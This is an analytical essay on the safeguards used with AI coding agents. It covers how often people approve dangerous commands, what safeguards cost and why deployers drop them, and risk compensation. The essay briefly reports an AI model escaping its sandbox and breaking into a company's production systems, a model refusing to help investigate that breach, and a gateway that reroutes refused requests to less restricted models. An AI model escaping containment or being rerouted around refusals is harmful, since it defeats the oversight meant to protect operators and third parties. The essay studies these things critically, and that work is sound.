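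Letting people set their own rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automatic review by a model, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants evidently wanted to keep control and had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them while the agent was working, but they explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

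### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

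The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had blocked. Neither caught the remaining 110.

Judging by these figures, human review would have added little as a second check. If the testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through, the number of commands caught would have risen from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were, if anything, harder for people to catch too. Testers might have looked even less closely at a command if they had known that a classifier had already approved it.

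Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If it came late mainly for testers who clicked quickly, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also cannot be the main explanation for the misses, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

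A more likely reason is that the testers had little to lose. They were not working on their own code, and a deleted file in a test environment would not have mattered to them. A programmer with access to a company's live database has far more reason to read the prompt. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, which suggests that the stakes affect how closely at least some people look. The true rate for people doing their own work could therefore be well above 13.6%, although the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The experiment cannot show how much the rates differ.

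The comparison with auto mode is also limited. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that looks for known kinds of damage. Auto mode did somewhat worse on the real cases of overreach in Anthropic's earlier test, where the danger often depended on what the user had meant. Anthropic also reports no false-positive rates from the experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode is unlikely to have done well that way, because its false-positive rate on Anthropic employees' traffic was 0.4%, but that figure comes from different people doing different work.

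Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that approval prompts can take time on every action and still give little protection. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the operator catches 13.6% of those, the operator has to answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous action stopped. That takes more than 20 hours at ten seconds a prompt, and about four hours at two seconds, which is hardly enough time to read one. An operator who caught half of the dangerous actions would need 2,000 prompts for each one stopped, or about five and a half hours at ten seconds a prompt. Catching that many would take close attention, which the operator would have to sustain through 999 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

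## How cost decides which safeguards deployers keep

A safety overhead budget is the most safety overhead a deployer will accept. A deployer might write one down, for instance as a limit on added delay, but more often outsiders have to infer it from which safeguards the deployer keeps and which it turns off. The phrase does not appear to have a settled meaning. Security researchers usually speak of performance overhead, and Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking company Cisco, calls the disruption caused by refusals a "safety penalty", but neither term refers to the limit a deployer will accept.

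### Weighing harm against cost

In principle, a deployer should keep a safeguard if the harm it averts is worth more than it costs:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance that an unprotected system causes a serious loss in a given year, e is the share of such losses the safeguard prevents, L is the size of the loss, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost. The deployer has to base its decision on estimates of all four.

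Suppose a programmer whose time costs $90 an hour answers 200 approval prompts a day at ten seconds each. The prompts cost $50 a day, or $12,500 over 250 working days. Suppose also that an unchecked agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. If the programmer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the prompts avert an expected $2,720 a year, and dropping them looks sensible. An automatic checker that caught 89% would avert an expected $17,800 a year and would be worth having at any annual cost below that.

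In practice, nobody knows the yearly chance of a loss (here 2%), and experience is a poor guide to it. A deployer that ran its agent with no checks would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a loss, and it would save the cost of the safeguard each year. Most deployers that drop a worthwhile safeguard will therefore see nothing to make them regret it.

Deployers see a safeguard's bills, delays and blocked jobs every day, but the harm it prevents is much harder to see. When a checker stops a command that would have deleted the wrong files, the programmer sees only an interruption and may well count it as a false alarm.

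The calculation also changes if other people bear part of the loss. If the deployer would pay a quarter of the $1 million and its customers the rest, the automatic checker saves the deployer only $4,450 a year. The deployer would drop the checker if it cost $5,000, even though it prevents total losses of more than three times that amount. Contracts or laws that make the deployer pay for its customers' losses would bring its own savings closer to the total losses prevented.

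Deployers can also keep too many safeguards. After a bad incident, they may overestimate the chance of another. A manager who is held responsible for accidents but not for lost time also has little reason to remove a useless approval prompt.

### Overhead limits in computer security

Computer security has a longer record of which protections people were willing to adopt. Programs written in the languages C and C++ are prone to memory corruption, in which a bug lets an attacker overwrite part of a running program's memory and sometimes take control of the program. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most went unused. In their 2013 paper *SoK*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues compared the defences and asked why.

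"SoK: Eternal War in Memory" found that protections that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% were rarely widely adopted. Some people in the industry wanted the average slowdown below 5%. The rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defences, reflected that view and came close to setting a written limit on slowdown.

| Protection | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In use in 2013 |
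|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the processor from running data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies, secret values that reveal some kinds of overwriting | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack, a second copy of the addresses a program returns to | 5% | 12% | No |
| Randomising the location of the whole program, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump | 16% | 45% | No |
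| Full memory safety | 116% | 300% | No |

The protections in use had almost no average overhead, and even the shadow stack, at 5%, was not in use. These figures therefore fit a 3% limit on acceptable overhead as well as a 10% limit. They are also rough, because most come from the tools' own developers, who used different machines and test programs.

Compatibility mattered as well as speed. Szekeres and colleagues blame it for the failure of some defences with fairly low overhead, including control-flow integrity, which did not work properly with existing software libraries that lacked the same protection. Address randomisation isolates the effect of speed better, because Linux distributors accepted the technique and declined only the part that slowed programs noticeably. Most distributions already randomised the location of shared libraries, with negligible overhead, but left the main program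 at a fixed address because moving it too would have slowed programs by about 10%.

Reducing a safeguard's overhead can change whether deployers keep it. Preventing processors from running data as code became practical everywhere once processors enforced the rule themselves. Anthropic has similarly cut the computing overhead of AI misuse classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%. The 10% figure doesn't apply directly to AI, however, because it refers to a slowdown in everything a program does, whereas a classifier that runs alongside the model may increase operating costs without delaying users.

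The same survey sets an even stricter standard for false alarms than for slowness, under which a protection that causes faults in normal operation is unacceptable in production. Auto mode, with its 0.4% false-positive rate, would fail that standard. Operators can tolerate that rate because a blocked agent usually tries another way, while a conventional program may crash after a false alarm.

Deployers sometimes remove safeguards they have already adopted. Spectre, a family of processor flaws that became public in 2018, lets a program read memory it should not be able to access. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and working ahead. The fixes limited some of this guessing and slowed computers noticeably. *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the Linux distribution Ubuntu has since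 turned off some of these fixes for a 20% gain in performance.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided with Intel's security team to drop Spectre protections only from Compute Runtime, Intel's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The two companies reasoned that the kernel, the core of the operating system, already protected against Spectre, so a second set of protections added too little security to justify the lost speed. Anyone using a modified kernel without Spectre protections gets a warning. Schneier, a security expert, agrees with the decision.

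Canonical and Intel judged e in the formula by how much the second protection added to the first. An operator who turns off approval prompts because the agent runs in a sandbox is reasoning the same way. This reasoning holds only if the remaining protection covers what the discarded one did. Two security teams checked this for Ubuntu, but an operator may assume it about a sandbox without checking.

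### The compliance budget

Safeguards can use processor time, but many also require effort from the people who work with them. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their decisions depended on the drawbacks and benefits they expected from compliance, both for themselves and for the company. The researchers proposed that employees have a limited budget of effort for security and that companies should manage it as carefully as money.

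Beautement and colleagues describe people as complying up to a point, after which compliance declines. Under the formula above, a deployer can judge each safeguard separately. But if all the safeguards draw on one budget of effort, a safeguard that would be worth having by itself can do harm by using up effort that a better one needed.

Suppose an operator will tolerate ten minutes of approval prompts a day, enough for 60 prompts at ten seconds each. If the agent asks only about its 20 riskiest actions each day, the operator may read every request. If it asks 200 times, the operator runs out of patience and starts clicking without reading or turns the prompts off, which also removes the 20 useful ones. Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists, but they can't show what it is or whether people cross it suddenly or gradually.

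*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) found that employees at an energy company bypassed security measures that slowed their work. The study drew on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees. Half of the employees reported sharing passwords so that colleagues could get into systems quickly, because getting permissions changed "would take ages". Some managers regarded the sharing as normal. 53% had used their own unencrypted USB drives for data they considered sensitive, because the company's encrypted drives were slower and harder to use.

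One survey question described a team with a deadline, some of whose members couldn't open the files they needed. Arranging access would take about a week. The most popular of the four workarounds, chosen by 32.6% of respondents, was to email the restricted archive to everyone on the team's mailing list. The people who chose it also rated it the second riskiest option, so ignorance of the danger can't fully explain their choice. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, but a security breach as only possible. Kirlappos and colleagues sum up interviewees' attitude to their workarounds as "we've done it many times and nothing bad happened".

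The researchers also found reasons for noncompliance that less tiresome safeguards would not have removed. Some employees misunderstood the risk, believing for example that a Windows password protected the data on a stolen laptop. Others could not comply because the encrypted drives were too small for their files.

The researchers thought companies shared the responsibility because they rewarded productivity and rarely punished breaches. One company publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, but it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month to enforce this.

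All of this evidence concerns perceived cost. Employees told interviewers what they had done and chose between imagined options, but nobody timed how long the encrypted drives took. The evidence is therefore weaker for measuring what the safeguards cost than for predicting whether people will use them, since people act on the cost they perceive.

### How Claude Code users avoided approval prompts

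For AI agents, there are records of what people did. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of those actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that ran a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which gives an agent almost the same freedom. The wording suggests that the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection that approval prompts provide. If they are shares of the users with rules, about a quarter of all active users gave it up. The share of users with such rules was rising by about one percentage point a week.

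A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode at least once or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

These figures are better evidence than a survey because they record settings that people chose while doing their own work, but they don't show why people chose them. A programmer may have written a Python rule without realising how much it allowed, out of misunderstanding as well as impatience. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" may have been approving a harmless command, and some of the sessions without checks probably ran in containers, where a mistake would do less damage. A quarter of sessions could also come from far fewer than a quarter of users if the heaviest users are the most likely to bypass the checks. Anthropic published the figures when it announced that auto mode would replace approval prompts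 as the default, so it had an interest in showing how poorly the prompts worked.

Evidence about motives comes from testimony. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Trębacz and colleagues gave a similar account of OpenAI's Codex. Both accounts come from companies that sell an alternative to approval prompts, but they fit what Kirlappos and colleagues heard from employees with no product to promote.

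Anthropic also reports that among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes. This difference doesn't measure how much the prompts slow work down, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch. But if auto mode accounted for all of it, the time saved on clicking would explain less than a third, since answering 200 prompts at ten seconds each takes about 7% of an eight-hour day. Much of the rest might come from agents no longer waiting for answers. In that case, a programmer who considers only the clicking would underestimate the delay the prompts cause.

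A developer can also lower the price of a safeguard. Users originally paid for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier consumes. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise customers and on cloud platforms. Anthropic now pays for the classifier's computing power on those four plans, but users still experience the delay and the false blocks.

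Auto mode became the default on most of those plans a week later, so a rise in its use would not show how much the price had mattered. Anthropic said that users who had set a different default might see a single message asking whether to switch, and that nothing would change for those who had pinned one. A programmer who pinned the bypass setting because of the old prompts could therefore keep it long after that reason no longer applied. People may be just as slow to change their beliefs about a safeguard's cost. For example, a biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have had no reason to notice when Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards in August.

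### Refusals and the choice of model

Users can't turn off a refusal built into someone else's model the way they can turn off an approval prompt. A deployer that finds the refusals too costly has to apply for looser safeguards, if the developer offers them, or use another model.

Cisco Talos recommends that security teams prepare for the second course. It argues that defenders need to examine malicious software and working attacks, which cautious models refuse to discuss, while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, being tested without its usual guardrails, escaped its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run),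 but the switch delayed its response.

Talos advises teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a backup that they control. Teams could host a model themselves, rent capacity from a provider that adds no refusals of its own, or share a model with other organisations in their industry. They could also use a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a less restricted model. Talos wants the organisation using the model to choose the safeguards, and does not oppose safeguards as such.

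This is an opinion piece based on one incident. It gives no refusal rates, and Hugging Face, as Talos acknowledges, is unusually well placed to change models quickly. Its advice to measure refusals is still sound, because a team that knows its refusal rate doesn't have to rely on its memory of one frustrating incident. The rate would be more useful if the team also recorded which refusals were justified. An automatic gateway doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. If an intruder or a careless employee asks for something the first model rightly refuses, the gateway passes the request to a model that will answer it, so the original safeguard only delays the answer briefly.

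Refusals do not seem to be the main reason companies in general turn to open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that companies were adopting them for their low cost, ability to be customised and performance close to the best available. They obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

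The two accounts concern different users. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Safeguards are unlikely to block a question about a late delivery, so we can infer little from these companies' reasons about teams that analyse malicious software. Three companies are also a small sample, and companies may not tell a congressional committee all their motives. Still, the committees based their conclusion on companies' accounts of choices they had made, while Talos is recommending what security teams should do.

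A company that switches models to save money may unintentionally change its safeguards, because each model comes with its developer's refusal training. That training is also easier to remove from downloaded weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to reduce their initial costs. That is a sweeping opinion, but a company could behave this way without finding any safeguard burdensome if it left safety out when comparing models.

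### Competition

A deployer's budget may also depend on what its rivals do. If a safeguard delays a product by a month, the deployer loses little when nobody else is selling a similar product, but it could lose the whole market if a competitor is about to release one.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers recruited online, asked each to play a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half.

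Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two split if they were tied.

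At the end of the game, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose the unsafe option in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The payoffs imply the following average earnings for a player who makes the same choice throughout a nine-round race:

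| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, staying safe is better against a rival who always stays safe, but much worse against one who never does. Mixing safe and unsafe rounds can be even more tempting. Against a rival who always chooses safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win the prize. Even in the 90% group, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player earns about 99 on average. It is therefore not very surprising that participants in all three groups often chose unsafe development.

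The experiment confirmed neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants facing a 90% maximum risk chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices. The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis done afterwards, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

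The clearest of those patterns was that players imitated their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored players' first moves. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, falling behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

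Fernández Domingos and Han recorded how people made real choices, which is evidence that most arguments about AI races lack. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one. The participants were also playing a short game in which they risked only their own earnings, unlike executives deciding whether to keep a classifier. Companies that can pass part of the loss to customers would have a stronger incentive to choose the unsafe option, while those that risk lawsuits or their reputation might be more careful.

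## What counts as risk compensation

Risk compensation happens when people take more risk because a safeguard makes them safer or makes them feel safer. In a 2000 review for injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. A deployer could do this by letting its agent do more after paying for a safeguard.

A programmer who installs an automatic checker and then lets an agent delete files, trusting the checker to catch any mistakes, is engaging in risk compensation. If the programmer would have allowed the deletions anyway to meet a deadline, it isn't risk compensation, because the checker didn't affect the decision. The term can apply even when nobody ends up less safe. If the checker catches nearly every bad deletion, the programmer may run less risk than before, though more than if they had installed the checker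 and changed nothing else.

### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that risk compensation uses up:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if behaviour had not changed)

Suppose an unchecked agent takes ten harmful actions a month, and a new checker blocks 80% of them. If the operator behaves as before, two get through, so the expected reduction is eight.

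| Operator's response | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions that get through | Actual reduction | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0% |
| Gives the agent twice as much to do | 20 | 4 | 6 | 25% (partial) |
| Gives it five times as much | 50 | 10 | 0 | 100% (complete) |
| Gives it eight times as much | 80 | 16 | −6 | 175% (more than complete) |

A partial offset leaves the operator safer than before the checker was added, a complete offset leaves them equally safe, and a more than complete offset leaves them less safe.

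An operator cancels a safeguard's benefit completely by multiplying exposure by 1 divided by the miss rate. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so exposure would have to rise to about nine times its original level. The human testers missed 86.4%, so a 16% rise would be enough, which is why a weak safeguard that people trust is the easiest to cancel.

The table treats all harmful actions as equally bad. If wider permissions let a missed action delete a database instead of a single file, total harm may rise even as the number of incidents falls.

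Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on driving, uses an equivalent formula. It multiplies the expected change in safety by 1 + f, where f is people's response, so the offset is −f. The offset can be negative, for instance if fastening a seat belt reminds drivers that crashes happen and they drive more carefully. The chapter objects to the term "risk compensation" because it implies an explanation for the response it names.

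That objection applies to the offset formula too, because a shortfall in safety can have causes other than risk compensation. If the checker in the example actually blocks only 60% of harmful actions, four get through each month even though the operator has changed nothing. The formula then gives 25%, the same as for the operator who doubled the agent's work. To attribute a shortfall to risk compensation, researchers have to measure exposure as well as harm.

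### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. In this theory, people constantly compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept, and act to remove any difference (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). A driver who feels safer than the target speeds up, and one who feels less safe slows down. A safeguard therefore has no lasting benefit unless it changes the target, so the long-run offset is always about 100%, whereas risk compensation doesn't predict the size of the offset.

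Vrolix also reports the criticism that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their targets or how to measure them. Without an independent measurement, a defender of the theory can explain away any lasting improvement in safety by saying the target must have changed.

Experiments with face masks show how people can compensate without returning to their original level of risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 4,500 encounters in Paris in which testers stood a metre away from pedestrians and asked for directions. Pedestrians came an estimated 1–4 cm closer when the tester wore a mask. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, people stood 12–18% closer to masked characters. Those who thought the mask reduced their risk the most moved the closest, and those who thought it made no difference showed no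 clear change. The researchers assumed that a mask only halves the risk of infection and that people respond by coming 15 cm closer, and found that the mask still left people better protected.

Aranguren and colleagues regard the link between perceived risk and distance as support for Wilde's mechanism. But at the distances they had chosen, participants rated their chance of infection 36–51% lower with the mask. If they had been aiming for a fixed level of perceived risk, they should have kept moving closer until the ratings were about equal, though ordinary manners may have stopped them.

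### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Moral hazard arises when one party can shift losses onto another, as when an insured driver takes less care because the insurer will pay. An operator who bears every loss has no moral hazard but may still respond to a safeguard by taking more risk.

Risk compensation and moral hazard can occur together. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) consider agents whose mistakes a system can undo automatically, for example by releasing a held payment. They suggest that easy recovery may tempt developers to let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. The developer would gain a smoother product, while others would bear the burden of constant reversals. They present this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in working systems. To tell how much of the effect was moral hazard, we would need to know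 whether the developer would still loosen the checks if it had to pay for every failure.

Automation complacency is a loss of vigilance in people who supervise a system that seems reliable. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of AI agents that manage people's privacy, warns that users may "offload vigilance entirely". Their attention can drift without any decision to accept more risk, and the agent's permissions may stay the same. By contrast, an operator who stops reading commands because a checker reads them is engaging in risk compensation, deliberately giving up some protection to save time. The two may look the same from the outside, and both reduce the safeguard's benefit.

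People may also take risks because they have stopped caring about them. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, calls this disinhibition and gives drunkenness as an example. An exhausted operator's decision to turn off every check may be closer to disinhibition than to risk compensation, since no safeguard prompted it.

A safeguard can also crowd out other safety work. If a company installs a classifier and then dismisses the staff who tested its agents for weaknesses, it loses protection even though the agents do the same work as before. The offset formula includes this loss unless researchers hold other safety work constant. Some definitions of risk compensation also include it. Aranguren and colleagues, for example, use the term for relaxing one precaution after adopting another. Crowding out is still worth distinguishing from expanding what agents are allowed to do, because limiting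 agents' permissions would not stop a company from dismissing its testers.

Selection is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Suppose a survey finds that agents inside sandboxes have broader permissions than agents outside them. Operators who were already planning risky work may have chosen a sandbox for that reason, in which case the sandbox didn't make them bolder.

Selection can also hide risk compensation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire cars with airbags and antilock brakes. Such drivers could speed up after buying the safer car and still be more careful than everyone else, so simply comparing drivers with and without these features would not reveal the change. Assigning safeguards at random avoids the problem. Following the same people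 before and after they adopt a safeguard also helps, provided nothing else changes at the same time.

### The argument that visible safeguards make agents no safer

Risk compensation is sometimes offered as a reason to doubt that safeguards help at all. Applied to AI agents, the argument needs five premises:

1. Operators notice the safeguard.
2. They believe it lowers the risk.
3. They gain from giving the agent wider permissions.
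4. They are free to widen them.
5. The added exposure cancels the protection.

The first four claims adapt conditions from Hedlund's review, which Vrolix lists as visibility, effect, motivation and control. Hedlund's "effect" is broader than belief, though, because it includes physical changes such as brakes that make a car easier to drive. He also used the conditions to judge how likely compensation is, and meeting them doesn't guarantee it. An operator could notice a safeguard, believe in it, and have both the freedom and a reason to widen permissions, yet prefer to keep the extra safety. The argument also depends on the claim that the added exposure cancels the protection, which is not among Hedlund's conditions.

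Some work supports the idea that people have to notice a safeguard before they respond to it. Science Serving Society reported no known case in which a safety change invisible to road users had produced a measurable response. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage faster driving, while shatterproof windscreens do not. An operator can hardly miss an approval prompt, but may never learn that a classifier is running on the developer's servers.

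An experiment in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) challenges this premise. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in laboratory tests, although they thought it was only a mount and it could not have protected them from anything in the tests. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded participants of safety. If they are right, a safeguard might make people bolder even if they do not notice it as a safeguard, but they would not be responding to a real reduction in risk.

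Operators' beliefs about a safeguard can matter as much as its actual effect. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which roads become safer when actual safety increases more than perceived safety, and more dangerous when perceived safety increases more. An operator who overestimates what a sandbox covers is in the dangerous position, because their confidence has grown more than their protection.

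How much operators stand to gain depends partly on how careful they were to begin with. Vrolix takes several factors from the traffic researcher Rune Elvik, including whether people had already adjusted their behaviour to the risk. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened. Similarly, a programmer who has been withholding file access has a precaution to give up, whereas one who already bypasses every check does not. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) found in a mathematical model that stronger risk aversion increases the relative size of the offset. A plausible reason is that cautious people have more precautions to relax.

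Administrators can lock an agent's settings so that operators can't widen its permissions. Exposure can still increase, because an operator can give the agent more tasks within those permissions or leave it running for longer.

Even if operators respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, the increase may not be enough to cancel its benefit. If a checker blocks 80% of harmful actions and operators triple the agent's work, there are still 40% fewer harmful actions than without the checker. Anyone claiming that the checker is useless has to show that exposure rose at least fivefold, or that the harm from each missed action grew enough to make up the difference.

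### Hard cases

A programmer who approves more of an agent's requests because safeguards limit what it can do is showing risk compensation, while one who does so after six months without trouble is simply learning from the agent's record, provided that record reflects the agent's own behaviour. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that experience with a particular agent or model had made them more willing to grant permissions. In the survey that followed, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permissions when they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions.

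If a checker was running throughout, the agent's record may be weak evidence of how safe it is. Suppose an unchecked agent causes harm once a month on average, at random times. The chance of six months without harm is about 0.25%, but it rises to about 30% with a checker that blocks 80% of harmful actions. A programmer who sees a clean record and decides that the agent is harmless may be attributing the checker's effect to the agent. Their extra confidence then comes from the safeguard, even though they think of it as trust in the agent, and they may turn the checker off.

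Granting an agent file access only inside a sandbox is a clearer case of risk compensation, because the operator gives the permission on account of the sandbox. The offset may still be close to zero. If the agent can reach only a disposable copy of the files and has no network access, there is little it can damage or leak.

When a firm automates a task that it would not have automated without a safeguard, this counts as risk compensation. But no agent was doing the task before, so there was no agent harm for the safeguard to reduce, and the formula divides by zero. One solution is to calculate the offset across all of the firm's agents, counting harm from the new task against reductions elsewhere. To judge the new task by itself, the firm has to compare it with what happened before. If clerks used to make errors costing $3,000 a year and the protected agent's errors cost $2,000 a year, automation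 has reduced harm. If nobody did the task before, the full $2,000 is added harm.

A model's own behaviour sometimes gets worse under a safeguard. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents playing residents of a facility where an authority figure made increasingly coercive demands. In most groups, some or all of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful requests and protect the vulnerable. An index of group breakdown rose when the agents produced more sexual content and private monologue, and fell when they used more protective language. In the first study, with 150 simulations, giving the instructions to more agents lowered the index sharply in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire" and likens it to risk homeostasis.

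The comparison is misleading because no operator saw a safeguard and decided to take more risk. The simulated events were the same under all instructions, so exposure did not change. The instructions affected the model's output directly, much as a medicine can have a harmful side effect in some patients. Such an effect reduces the expected benefit even when behaviour stays the same, whereas risk compensation is a change in behaviour that offsets the benefit. The finding is also limited, since the index counts keywords and the reversal in Japanese did not hold across all three model families Fukui tested. An agent that took riskier actions after being told a sandbox would undo its mistakes would be much closer to risk compensation.

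### When using up a safety margin makes sense

Taking more risk when a safeguard is in place can be a sensible choice. In the model that Winston and colleagues use, drivers weigh the time they save by driving faster against the chance and severity of an injury. An airbag reduces the expected harm from driving fast, so a driver may reasonably drive faster. Depending on their preferences, drivers may keep all, some or none of the added safety, or end up less safe than before.

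The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib in 2023, argues that being able to drive faster is a benefit, which we miss if we count only deaths and injuries. He also describes giving up speed for safety, slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 when his young daughter took off her seat belt to fetch a book from the back of the car.

The same reasoning applies to an operator with 100 tasks that an agent could do. Without a checker, each task has an expected loss of $50, so the operator hands over only the 20 tasks worth more than that, which average $80. A free checker that prevents 80% of the losses cuts the expected loss to $10 a task. The operator now gains by handing over another 60 tasks, which are worth $30 on average.

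| | No checker, 20 tasks | Checker, 20 tasks | Checker, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $1,600 | $1,600 | $3,400 |
| Expected losses | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |
| Net benefit | $600 | $1,400 | $2,600 |

Expanding to 80 tasks uses up 75% of the expected safety gain but leaves the operator $1,200 better off. Someone who looked only at losses would see them fall from $1,000 to $800 and might conclude that the checker was barely worth installing.

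This works only if the operator is right about how effective the checker is. If the checker prevents only 20% of the losses, each task carries an expected loss of $40, and the 80 tasks bring a net benefit of $200, which is less than the operator would have gained from 20 tasks with no checker.

Other people may also bear some of the risk. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) point out that a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt and airbag endangers pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from either. A backup can have a similar effect, because it may restore the operator's files after a mistake but can't recall customer records that the agent has sent to a stranger.

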